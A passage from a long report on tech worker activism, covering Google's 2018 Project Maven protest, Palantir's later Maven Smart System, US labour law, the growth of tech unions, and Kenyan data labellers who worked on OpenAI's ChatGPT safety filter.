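Reporting from the time best supports the explanation that Google feared losing researchers. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that the company hoped to head off a rebellion, and that many of its top AI researchers saw Maven as a first step towards advanced weapons. Greene said that Google had worked closely with its leading AI researchers on the principles. But not everyone who resigned was a hard-to-replace AI specialist. Tyler Breisacher, who left in April, was a software developer on Google's infrastructure. If scarce talent decided the matter, it was because management did not want to provoke people who had stayed.

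Google's tradition of open argument helps explain how the protest spread, but it is less helpful in explaining why the protest succeeded. Staff could organise on message boards and mailing lists, and they had precedents such as the 2015 reversal, after objections from employees and users, of a ban on sexually explicit material on Blogger, the company's blogging service. Yet managers listened to objections to Maven for about three months while defending the contract, and Breisacher thought they had become worse at listening since he joined in 2011. The culture may partly explain why the revolt happened at Google and not at Amazon, which also handled some Maven work, but the difference could also be due to the press having made Google the face of the programme.

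Executives worried about the press from the start. In September 2017, Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the contract was "red meat to the media". When Greene announced the decision, she reportedly said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today. Three people gave this account to Gizmodo, and Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reprints it. The Intercept had published the leaked emails the day before, but the timing may be a coincidence, since Greene made the announcement at a weekly meeting and management could have decided earlier. Press coverage and staff pressure were hard to separate. Greene later explained that she had not corrected her $9 million figure sooner because, "in the current climate of leaks", the correction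 would have started another round of stories.

The last explanation, that the contract was too small to fight over, fits the money Google had been promised but not the money it hoped for. Management also defended the contract from March until the end of May, and Google stayed in the competition for JEDI after giving up Maven. It withdrew in October, but by then it had another reason to, because it lacked security certifications that Amazon and Microsoft already held. The modest size of the existing contract probably allowed management to concede once the threat to recruitment and reputation looked serious. Nobody outside the company can say how much each threat mattered, because the evidence about motives consists of a few leaks and anonymous accounts of one meeting.

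### Belfield's forecast

In early 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT's release, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, examined whether such victories would continue. He analysed the AI community, in which he included academics and campaigners as well as company staff, partly as workers bargaining with their employers.

Belfield took five sources of bargaining strength from earlier research and thought four favoured the workers. Technology products need constant upkeep, so a company cannot easily wait out a dispute, and companies that sell to the public have to worry about public opinion. AI firms relied on highly skilled people who were hard to replace and in short supply. These workers also seemed willing to act. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people in AI had left an employer over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of tech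 workers generally. The exception was the structure of bargaining, which favoured employers because few workers had unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

He expected the nature of the products, the reliance on skill and the employers' structural advantage to last. He was unsure whether demand for talent would keep exceeding supply, and whether a larger AI community would still share values. Estimates of the number of specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, so the scarcity that much of his argument depended on was hard to measure.

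Belfield also treated the dispute over military AI as a game among three players, the government, company managers and employees, each of whom could block a change. The government and managers had apparently believed they were the only two players and had not prepared for the employees. He noted that this could change if the Pentagon's proposed ethics principles brought it closer to Silicon Valley.

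The questions Belfield left open proved to be the important ones. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google signed a new AI agreement with the Pentagon in 2026 despite objections from staff, whose letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May. A DeepMind researcher told the magazine that many colleagues did not know about the deal. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened staff and that the company had learned from 2018 to shut down many of the internal mailing lists on which people organised. She also said managers believe AI may be able to replace engineers, which threatens the reliance on skilled labour that Belfield expected to continue.

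None of his five factors covered what rival companies would accept. By 2026 several rivals had agreed to similar terms, and Google could point out that it was not alone. The 2018 signers had faced an early version of this argument and replied that Maven was no less risky for Google because Microsoft and Amazon were also participating, since Google's history and its direct contact with billions of users set it apart.

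### Where the work went

One objection to the campaign is that Google's refusal would only move the work to other companies. *Pentagon Will Expand AI Project Prompting Protests at Google* (Simonite, 2018), published three days before Greene's announcement, reported that Maven also used other companies, that its algorithms were already helping to identify possible Islamic State targets, and that it was about to expand into new areas. A month after the contract became public, the Pentagon gave the programme another $100 million.

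Others took over Google's part of the work piece by piece. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on ordinary Google cloud servers. He did not explain what Google would be paid for this. According to Kraus, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, and a different company maintained them. That arrangement lasted until early 2020, when Apple bought the company and stopped its Maven work.

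The map display went to Palantir, a data-analysis company that Cukor had known since 2009. After Google decided to leave, he flew to see Palantir's engineers and asked them to build the interface. They were reluctant at first, because they wanted to analyse the data as well as display it. Palantir then developed a pilot over six months, in competition with other firms. TechForge (2019) said that Palantir had taken up the contract Google dropped, which is roughly right for the interface but not for the image-recognition algorithms.

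Palantir's product became the Maven Smart System. It combines drone video, satellite images and many other sources on a single map, and lets an officer select a target, compare available weapons and order a strike. An American army corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the same corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukrainian forces, as many as 267 in one day.

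Maven has grown very quickly since then. A five-year contract in 2024 was to extend the system to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By May 2025 it reportedly had more than 20,000 users, and the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract above $1 billion. NATO acquired its own version that spring. A senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Between those dates the United States went to war with Iran. Another official said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

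In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's budget. Every combatant command was already using it, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract for it at the end of November.

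Other companies had therefore taken over nearly all of the work within a few years. Much of the later system goes far beyond anything Google had agreed to build in 2017, so its size is not a measure of the work Google refused. But anyone who signed the letter hoping to keep AI out of drone warfare did not succeed.

### Delay, cost and precedent

One reply to the objection is that the protest at least slowed Maven down. Kraus calls Google's departure a "major setback" for the programme, and some Maven supporters agree. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one member of the Maven team blamed resistance at Google, asserting that they would have lived if it had not delayed the deployment of AI on drone video. Maven had no part in the strike, and nobody can establish that better software would have recognised the victims. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract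 said that people making such arguments "always say it will save lives" but "don't really specify how".

The delay was probably short. Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest, and Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan. Opponents of military AI also achieved little with whatever time they gained. More than a decade of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons has not produced even an agreed definition of autonomy.

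Another reply is that Google's refusal made Maven more expensive or worse, and it did, but only for a time. Cukor had regarded Google as the best team available, and after it left he had to find new contractors and persuade Palantir to take on a job it did not much want. He then lost a second supplier when Apple bought it. Palantir benefited from taking the work. Its business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one person who worked on Maven said that the project "brought Palantir back to life". Belfield had pointed out that Palantir relies on a few large clients and so has less to fear from public opinion than Google does. The work had therefore moved to a company where a similar protest would have had less chance of success. In Silver's history of the car industry, labour conflict eventually followed the factories to their new locations, but no revolt has forced Palantir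 to give up Maven.

The signers also had an answer that doesn't depend on results: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." They meant that Google would remain responsible for what the military did with its software, but the same reasoning applies to the engineers who build it. An engineer may refuse to help with a killing even if someone else is certain to take over. This is a good reason for an individual to refuse, but it gives no reason to think that refusal will act as a check on AI development.

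The protest achieved most as a precedent. It made Google wary of defence work for several years, and the company kept its public pledge on weapons until February 2025. Belfield judged in 2020 that activism had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the American military and technology firms. The claim of a temporary pause has held up better than the suggestion of lasting complications. Some employees also tried directly to stop the work from moving to other companies. In April 2018 the Tech Workers Coalition, a network of activists in the industry, started a petition asking IBM, Amazon and other large companies to refuse Pentagon work as well. If it had succeeded, the Pentagon would have had fewer possible suppliers, but Amazon and Microsoft continued to seek military contracts.

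Within Google, the precedent covered little besides weapons. In August 2018, two months after the principles appeared, staff learned that the company had been secretly developing a censored search engine for China, and they wrote another open letter. Two employees who circulated it complained that organising against one project after another, which they called "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", could not be the only safeguard.

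## How employers answered, and the first tech unions, 2018 to 2025

The next large protest at Google was about how the company treated its own staff. In October 2018 The New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, a co-founder of Android, $90 million after learning of an allegation of sexual misconduct against him, which Rubin has denied. On 1 November employees around the world walked out. The organisers said more than 20,000 people in 50 cities took part (Fortune, 2018). That would be about a fifth of the workforce, roughly four times the share that had signed the Maven letter.

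The organisers demanded safer ways to report harassment, public statistics on it, fairer pay, and an end to forced arbitration, which required employees to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. They also wanted an employee representative on the board, who would have voted on far more than harassment. According to Meyer (2018), in *Google Employees Are Staging Walk-Outs Over Sexual Harassment Across the Globe*, management approved the walkout, so it was closer to a demonstration than a strike.

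A week later Google made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, as Fortune's *Google Ends Forced Arbitration After Employee Walkout* (2018) reported. In 2019 it dropped the requirement for employees' other disputes too. Staff did not get a seat on the board. Forced arbitration was hard to defend in public, and ending it left Google with all its power over what it built and for whom.

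### The dismissals of 2019

A year after the walkout, Google fired five employees known for activism at work. Gizmodo's *Biden’s NLRB to Google* lists their causes as pay disparities, Google's contracts with the US border and immigration agencies, and its hiring of IRI Consultants, a firm that helps employers resist unions. Google accused Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman of leaking internal information. The fifth, Kathryn Spiers, had written a pop-up message telling colleagues about their right to organise. Google said it fired her for abusing her access to internal tools, according to KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize*.

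Eidelson (2021), in *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism*, reported that Berland acknowledged in testimony that he had signed up for alerts on changes to certain colleagues' calendars. He wanted to learn what part the consultants were playing in what he called the company's censorship of internal criticism. Google treated this as an abuse of access. Government prosecutors replied that the company had made the calendars available to staff.

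The Communications Workers of America (CWA) took the dismissals to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour law in most of the private sector. The agency's general counsel decides which cases to prosecute. In December 2020 the general counsel's office issued a complaint over the firing of Berland and Spiers, but not of Duke, Rivers and Waldman. According to the workers' lawyer, Laurie Burgess, the agency had concluded that the law did not protect these three workers' protest against Google's work for Customs and Border Protection. President Biden then replaced the general counsel, and in May 2021 the acting successor, Peter Sung Ohr, reversed the decision. Ohr wrote that Google had "arguably violated" the law in these three cases as well, Bloomberg reported.

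Berland settled privately that July, and the rest of the case went to trial in the summer. The judge ordered Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, to testify and ordered Google to produce more than 1,500 documents that it had tried to withhold as privileged. Masmoudi (2022) recounts that internal documents showed Google spending considerable time and money on monitoring activists and preparing anti-union material. Burgess described this effort, called Project Vivian, as an attempt to quell activism. The hearings stopped while the two sides fought over Walker's testimony, and in March 2022 the workers settled on undisclosed terms. Burgess told Dave and Love that the workers were emotionally exhausted. The judge dismissed the case, so no one ruled on whether Google had broken the law.

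After two years of trying to get her job back, Spiers told Vice, "There is no real recourse." Google was pleased that both sides had avoided years of proceedings. Eidelson explains that the NLRB can order an employer to reinstate someone with back pay but cannot impose punitive damages, and that appeals can take years. If each of the five earned $300,000 a year and waited three years for a ruling, back pay would come to at most $4.5 million, which Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about every nine minutes in 2021. A company that wanted to get rid of its best organisers could easily afford that.

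The workers also felt that the CWA and its new branch at Google had mishandled their cases and done too little to help with legal costs. The Google branch reached a private settlement with them too.

### What American law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied it to seven workers without a union who had walked out of a freezing machine shop. The action must relate to the workers' interests as employees. In 1978 the Court accepted that this could include political questions such as the minimum wage, but said that at some point the connection becomes too weak for the Act to apply.

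The Act excludes supervisors, defined as people with authority to hire, fire, discipline, assign or direct others using independent judgement. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy and put it into effect. An employer may therefore fire a supervisor for joining a protest even when the rest of the team is protected. Job titles do not determine who is a supervisor, so engineers who lead a project and assign its tasks may not know whether they are protected. Erik Olin Wright described such people as partly workers and partly not, but under the Act each of them is either covered or excluded.

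The Act also does not protect independent contractors, and it generally does not cover workers abroad. *The Future of Tech Labor* describes a campaign hurt by this geographic limit. Organisers could not include foreign colleagues in the bargaining unit, the group for whom a union negotiates. Management used their absence to portray the union as hostile to international staff, and the union lost.

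Protection from dismissal is separate from the right to bargain. A union gains that right when a majority in the bargaining unit chooses it, usually in an election that the NLRB runs. The employer must then negotiate in good faith over pay, hours and other conditions of employment, though it does not have to agree to anything. It may refuse to discuss most other business decisions. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about First National Maintenance, a cleaning company that had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on its staff, but not over the decision to drop the customer. An AI company could very probably use the same reasoning to avoid negotiating over whether to serve an army.

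Even employers' clear duties can be hard to enforce. In 2026 the CWA accused Microsoft of including more than 400 unionised video game workers in mass layoffs without negotiating, and asked the NLRB to step in, according to Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating*.

### A petition against a military contract

Suppose 300 engineers at a cloud company sign a petition against a contract for software that picks out targets in drone video. They have no union, and the company fires the ten who organised the petition. The engineers plainly acted together, but two of the ten had real authority to discipline their teams and probably have no legal case. The other eight must still show that the petition concerned their interests as employees.

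It is doubtful that the law protects workers whose petition argues only that the contract is immoral. NLRB lawyers reached opposite conclusions about the Google border protest within a few years, and the settlement prevented a ruling. The Biden appointees wanted to read the law broadly, and in March 2021 Ohr issued a memorandum calling for "vigorous enforcement" of the mutual aid clause (summarised for employers by the law firm Nixon Peabody, 2021). More recently, an NLRB attorney took a narrower view after Microsoft fired two workers who had organised a protest at its headquarters over the war in Gaza. The attorney concluded that the firings were lawful because the protest was not clearly enough tied to their work (Law360, *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*, 2026). Experts quoted in Law360's *Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections For Political Protest* thought the memo showed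 how hard it is to bring social and political causes under the Act. Such a memo does not bind the board, but the general counsel controls which cases go forward and can decline a case, and the workers then never get a hearing.

The engineers could strengthen their position by asking for something that concerns their own jobs, such as notice before the company assigns them to military work, or a right to decline it without penalty. The Maven letter contained little of this. Its signers came closest to an employment issue when they warned that Google would find it harder to compete for talent. They might have had no protection under the reasoning in the Microsoft memo.

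Legal protection also depends on how staff protest. OnLabor, a labour law blog, describes a worker who lost a job for posting a picture of a company bonus form. Peter Robb, the NLRB's general counsel during the first Trump administration, conceded that the post was protected activity but dropped the case because the worker knew that a colleague had "misappropriated the form". An engineer who attaches a confidential contract to a petition runs the same risk. Angry language has also become riskier. In September 2026 the board's Republican majority abolished tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected action, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

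| What the engineers do | Protection from dismissal | Would the employer have to bargain with a recognised union? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the company to cancel the contract because it is immoral | Doubtful | No |
| Ask for a right to decline military work without penalty | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Ask for severance pay if the contract ends and jobs go | Yes | Yes, over the effects on staff |
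| Publish the confidential contract | Doubtful at best | No |
| Occupy an executive's office | Probably no | No |

Some employees may not be able to take complaints to the NLRB. In 2026 it dismissed the case of engineers whom SpaceX had fired after an open letter criticising Elon Musk. Fox Business' *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action* reports that a regional director wrote that the board had no jurisdiction over the company. Another agency, which handles labour relations at railways and airlines, had decided that SpaceX fell under its own jurisdiction. SpaceX has bought the AI company xAI, so the decision could affect AI staff as well.

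If the eight engineers won on every point, the company would have to rehire them with back pay, but it could keep the military contract.

### A union without a majority

In 2020 Berland concluded that the "ultimate prevention" for such dismissals was organising, not legal action. American tech companies had kept unions out for decades. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, reportedly called staying non-union "essential for survival", according to KQED. KQED also describes failed or short-lived union drives among chip workers in the 1970s and IT workers in the 1990s. In 2019 Google subcontractors at HCL, an IT services firm, formed the first recognised union of software engineers in the United States, in Pittsburgh. Staff at the crowdfunding site Kickstarter soon followed. MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022) reports that a record number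 of American tech unions formed in 2021.

The best-known of these unions, the Alphabet Workers Union, went public in January 2021 as part of the Communications Workers of America, with a little over 200 members. It is a minority union, so people can join and pay dues without majority support among their colleagues, but the employer does not have to bargain with it. Alphabet had well over 100,000 employees, too many for the union to win a majority. Being a minority union also let it admit contractors, whom a conventional bargaining unit of Google engineers would have left out.

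A dispute over free speech shows most clearly what such a union can win. In August 2024, after a court ruled against Google in an antitrust case, Walker emailed all staff telling them to "refrain from commenting on this case, both internally and externally". The union filed a charge with the NLRB. The agency's docket, NLRB's *Google* (2024), records a settlement on 24 March 2025, and Alphabet Workers Union's *Union Victory Against Google’s Antitrust Gag Order* (2025) announced that the agreement protected the right of all Google workers to discuss the litigation. This was a gain for people who might want to criticise the company in public, but any single employee could have filed the same charge, and Google did not negotiate over how it runs its business.

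Contract workers for YouTube took the conventional route and won an NLRB order that Google bargain with their union. Google argued that it was not their employer because they worked for the outsourcing firm Cognizant, and it then let its contract with Cognizant expire. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled in April 2025 that the expiry made the case moot, which freed Google from the order to bargain, and threw out the finding that Google had jointly employed the workers.

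The Alphabet Workers Union now concentrates on job security. It wants Google to offer voluntary exit packages before it forces anyone out, end quotas for performance ratings, and protect workers on visas. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, told Bansal that conversations about organising had doubled in a year (*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, 2026). Members hope to make "more powerful demands" once they know how the company will handle their jobs.

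### Project Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

Google was much less tolerant of protests over military and government work in 2024 than in 2018. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to supply the Israeli government with cloud and AI services. The protesters believed Israel was using the technology in the war in Gaza, which Google denied. Google called the police and fired dozens of people within days. Claims Journal describes an NLRB complaint seeking reinstatement for about 50 workers whom Google had fired or put on leave.

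The money at stake partly explains the change. Google shares Nimbus with Amazon, but even half of the contract's total value would be 40 times the $15 million that Google had expected from its first Maven contract. The protesters were also fewer, and by occupying an office they gave Google a reason to fire them other than their opinions. In the leverage formula, V had risen a great deal and n was small, and Google kept the contract.

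Workers can go to court when the NLRB looks unpromising. In July 2026 a judge dismissed part of a retaliation lawsuit against Google by a former employee who had joined anti-Israel protests, but let the rest proceed, according to Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026). The ruling came more than two years after the sit-ins and left the surviving claims undecided.

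On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. The pledge had been the main written result of the Maven protest. Google now promises human oversight and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

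The pledge had lasted nearly seven years. Management had published it as a policy without any agreement with staff, so Google could withdraw it without asking them. A recognised union would probably have made little difference, because an employer may refuse to discuss a promise about which products to sell. A union could have protected the pledge only by making its removal damaging to Google in some other way.

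### Why well-paid professionals organised

*Unlikely Organizers* (2025) found that social activism by tech professionals at a company predicted labour activism there six months to a year later. Social activism concerns matters such as contracts, climate or discrimination, while labour activism concerns pay, job security and similar issues. Tan, Luka and Mazo compiled a data set of workplace activism by professionals such as engineers, product managers and designers, and tested the relationship using regression. The result suggests an explanation for tech unions other than the obvious one, that tech jobs got worse.

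Tan and colleagues' explanation starts with professional pride. Tech workers want their work to benefit society, so they protest when it seems not to. Through protest they meet one another and come into conflict with management, and they learn from that conflict that they have interests of their own to defend. Tan and colleagues took this idea from the sociologist Rick Fantasia, who had studied how solidarity among industrial workers grows out of conflict, and extended it to professionals. Marx had made a similar claim about how workers come to see themselves as a class.

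Timing alone cannot prove that one kind of protest led to the other. A company with many committed activists would probably see both anyway, and a shared cause such as a bad chief executive would produce the same sequence. The order of events does count against the view that hard times alone turned engineers into trade unionists. An earlier version of the research, Tan (2023), in *Tech Worker Organizing*, covered 2017 to 2022 and found that the shift towards labour organising did not result from the industry's downturn. It attributed the shift more to the growth of organising networks and expertise.

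Google loosely fits the pattern. Its staff protested over Project Maven and harassment in 2018, the company fired organisers in 2019, and workers announced a union in 2021. Emily Mazo, one of the researchers, told Bansal that employers had mostly retaliated against or ignored tech workers who protested over social issues, and that these workers had concluded that they and their bosses "did not have the same goals".

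*The Future of Tech Labor* looks more closely at how this happened. Its four researchers interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces for about 90 minutes each and grouped the answers by theme. They recruited through social media, a conference and the Tech Workers Coalition's Slack channel, and three of the researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns. Few interviewees were contractors or gig workers. The method is good for learning how campaigns begin and fail, but it cannot measure how often they do.

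Several campaigns started when a company fired someone who had spoken up. One organiser's colleagues formed a union to demand fairer disciplinary procedures after their company fired a "beloved" co-worker, and later used it to negotiate better severance during mass layoffs. Pay mattered more to people outside engineering. Some customer support workers earned about $30,000 a year, and one contractor did the same work as an employee at the next desk for a third of the pay.

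Interviewees also described many ways to stop a union. One company shut its internal Slack for several weeks, and organisers could no longer tell who still worked there. Another offered every employee a buyout, and so many accepted that the union dissolved. Buyers of several companies took on the staff as new hires and so did not have to recognise their unions. One start-up's investment agreement required its leaders to attest that there was no union activity. When a campaign became public, the investors withdrew, and management told staff that voting for the union would probably put the company out of business.

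Retaliation therefore had opposite effects in different places. Firing one popular colleague could bring workers together, while repeated layoffs made them afraid of being next. Workers on H-1B visas had the most to fear, because their right to stay in the country is tied to their employer.

### What changed in 2022

JS Tan, a co-author of *Unlikely Organizers*, and Clarissa Redwine, another former tech worker, spent years trying to unionise the industry and have published a book on why the effort mostly failed. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), they argue that until about 2022 a tech worker who felt badly treated could easily find another job, so employers offered perks and a good deal of freedom, and often lived up to the progressive values staff expected. Interest rates then rose sharply and employers became less willing to spend money to keep people,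 so c in the leverage formula fell.

Tan also thinks employers set out to "reset the balance of power". In Tan's account, companies targeted diversity teams, AI ethics groups and content moderators for job cuts because executives blamed progressive politics for unrest among their employees. Redwine puts the low point of organising in 2024 and early 2025, and says it has since revived, mostly over AI.

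The claim about interest rates is easier to accept than the claim about motive. Ethics and diversity teams bring in little revenue, so a company that only wanted to save money might also have cut them first. Some organisers in *The Future of Tech Labor* believed that layoffs had singled out their committees, but it is difficult to prove why one person was laid off when thousands of others were too. Layoffs can severely weaken organising whatever the motive. Tan and Redwine were trying to organise a strike at Twitter when Elon Musk bought it in 2022. After the cuts, one member of the organising committee remained, according to Open Society Foundations' *Can Tech Workers Take on the Oligarchs?*.

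Layoff figures support the general picture. Bansal reports close to 400,000 tech layoffs from the start of 2025 to mid-June 2026, including more than 150,000 in 2026. That leaves nearly 250,000 for all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by roughly a third in 2026. These totals do not subtract hiring in the same period, and they begin too late to show a turn in 2022, although Mazo also dates the rolling layoffs to late that year. They also cover the whole tech workforce, so they are weak evidence about the few specialists who train the largest AI models.

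Union membership is a poorer guide to tech workers' power. Mazo puts it at just under 6 per cent in the private tech industry, about the same as in the American private sector as a whole. Even the largest tech unions are small. About 2,100 tech workers at the University of California have joined an existing union there, and the New York Times Tech Guild has just over 700 members. But tech workers had hardly any unions in 2018, when Google gave up Maven. They later lost the power that came from being hard to replace, and had not built enough associational power to make up for it.

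### The strike at The New York Times

The Tech Guild represents the people who build and run the newspaper's website and apps. It struck for a first contract in November 2024, during the week of the presidential election, when the newspaper most needed its site to work. The Guild was militant, and participation was high. "Yet, when they struck, nothing (major) broke," Tan told Blanc (2026), in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*

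Tan's explanation is that much tech work is for the future, so an engineer who stops building a feature for next year causes no immediate disruption. Engineers also maintain systems that are already running, but most spend less time on this, and well-built software can run for a while without attention. The strike was a fair test of how much disruption such workers can cause, because the Guild had chosen the most favourable week it could.

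The Guild and the newspaper still agreed on a first contract in December 2024, about a month after the strike, with pay rises and protection against dismissal without good cause. The strike may have helped by showing management that members would act together, or the two sides may already have been close to agreement. Either way, it did not destroy the union. Tan and Redwine treat the strike mainly as evidence about disruption, and they are right on that point, but a strike can be part of a successful negotiation even if it disrupts nothing.

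Tan and Redwine blame the usual American method of organising, which they call the "recognition playbook". Organisers quietly build a majority, win an election and then bargain for a contract, putting off open conflict until the end. Tan and Redwine argue that this suits a factory or a hospital, where workers already know what will happen if they stop work, but that tech workers have to find out. They say tech workers should therefore start disputes over concrete grievances long before anyone proposes a union, and learn from each one which teams the company cannot do without. Redwine expects that winning recognition at the largest cloud companies, on which much of the AI industry depends, would take a decade or more.

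Others have called for bolder tactics. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (2025) reports some appetite among tech workers for more radical action, and argues that a "radical flank" could make the wider movement more effective. Smith (2026), in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, wants organisers to look beyond labour law and shop-floor issues. Such tactics carry risks, as when Google used the Nimbus sit-ins to remove dozens of its most committed critics at once.

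Minority unions are a middle course because they can start disputes without waiting for an election. Tan thinks most workers at large tech companies will have to organise this way. Blanc is sympathetic to the approach but has heard that some of these unions turn into "cliquey pockets of self-selecting leftists", which would leave them with little support when they needed it.

Tan and Redwine's advice has a mixed record in recent disputes. In May 2026 Meta employees began a petition against software that records their computer use to train AI models. More than 1,600 signed, and the company agreed to let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. At Oracle, more than 600 people who had already lost their jobs wrote a joint letter asking for better severance. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters, which they then sent without gaining anything.

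## Data labellers and content moderators organise, 2019 to 2026

Engineers lost bargaining power after 2022, when they became easier to replace. Data workers never had much, because AI companies depend on them as a group but can replace almost any one of them. The group is large. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) gives an estimate of 100,000 outsourced content moderators alone.

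### What data workers do

A data labeller looks at an image, a video frame or a passage of text and attaches a tag from the client's list. A senior colleague checks the tags. Developers then train a model on the tagged examples until it can tag new material by itself.

Rating begins once a model can write. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a rater uses written guidelines on accuracy, tone and safety to choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first until the second scores its answers highly.

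Building a filter for harmful text requires people to label some of the worst material on the internet. GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was trained on web text and tended to produce violent, sexist and racist remarks. Perrigo (2023) explains in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that OpenAI had workers label passages describing abuse and violence, trained a detector on the labels, and built the detector into ChatGPT to catch such text before users saw it. Content moderators make similar judgements about live posts on Facebook or TikTok.

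Other tasks are harder to classify. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan worker who tagged pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day. Asia then worked a second job chatting with lonely people as the human behind AI sex bots, and developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

How much a strike could hurt a company depends partly on when the work is needed. Labels remain useful after labellers stop work, so a strike by labellers delays the next model without interrupting the current one. Moderators handle posts that arrive all day, so a large strike by moderators could have visible effects within hours.

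### The contracting chain

An AI company typically signs a contract with an outsourcing firm, which hires the workers or passes the job to a staffing agency. The AI company decides what the labels mean and may supply the software, while the outsourcing firm sets pay and shifts. OpenAI's contractor for the ChatGPT filter was Sama, a San Francisco firm with a large office in Nairobi. When Perrigo asked about conditions there, OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

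Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that OpenAI does not name its outsourcing firms and that confidentiality clauses often bar data workers from talking about their jobs.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said the rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. If OpenAI had paid enough extra to double the take-home pay of a worker earning $1.44 an hour, its rate would have risen by about 12 per cent, to $13.94, ignoring tax. OpenAI said the whole project cost about $150,000, which is half the bottom of the range Belfield cited for a new AI specialist's annual pay.

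### Sama's work on ChatGPT

The work began in November 2021. About three dozen people worked in three teams covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Employees told Perrigo they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some over 1,000 words long. Sama put the number at 70. Junior labellers earned a basic $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. The lowest hourly pay was below the $1.52 minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, although Sama said workers could earn up to $3.74.

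All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. They said that counselling was rare and unhelpful because managers wanted more output, while Sama said that therapists were available at any time. Payslips and internal documents support the pay figures. The evidence of harm is the four workers' testimony, though moderators elsewhere at Sama gave similar accounts.

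In February 2022 Sama also started collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400, including some in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early, citing the illegal content.

Managers gave employees another reason, TIME's 14 February investigation into Sama's Facebook moderators. Three days after it was published, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the firm would wind down the OpenAI work. Both reasons may be true. The workers had not asked for the cancellation, and one recalled telling management, "For us, it was a way to provide for our families." Most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and the rest lost their jobs.

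### The African Content Moderators Union

Sama's moderators had tried to organise before any of this became public. In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, formed a group called the Alliance with over 100 colleagues to negotiate over pay and mental health care. Sama fired him. Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Workers at Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT to register first African content moderators* (2023) reports that the group collapsed and Motaung had to leave Kenya.

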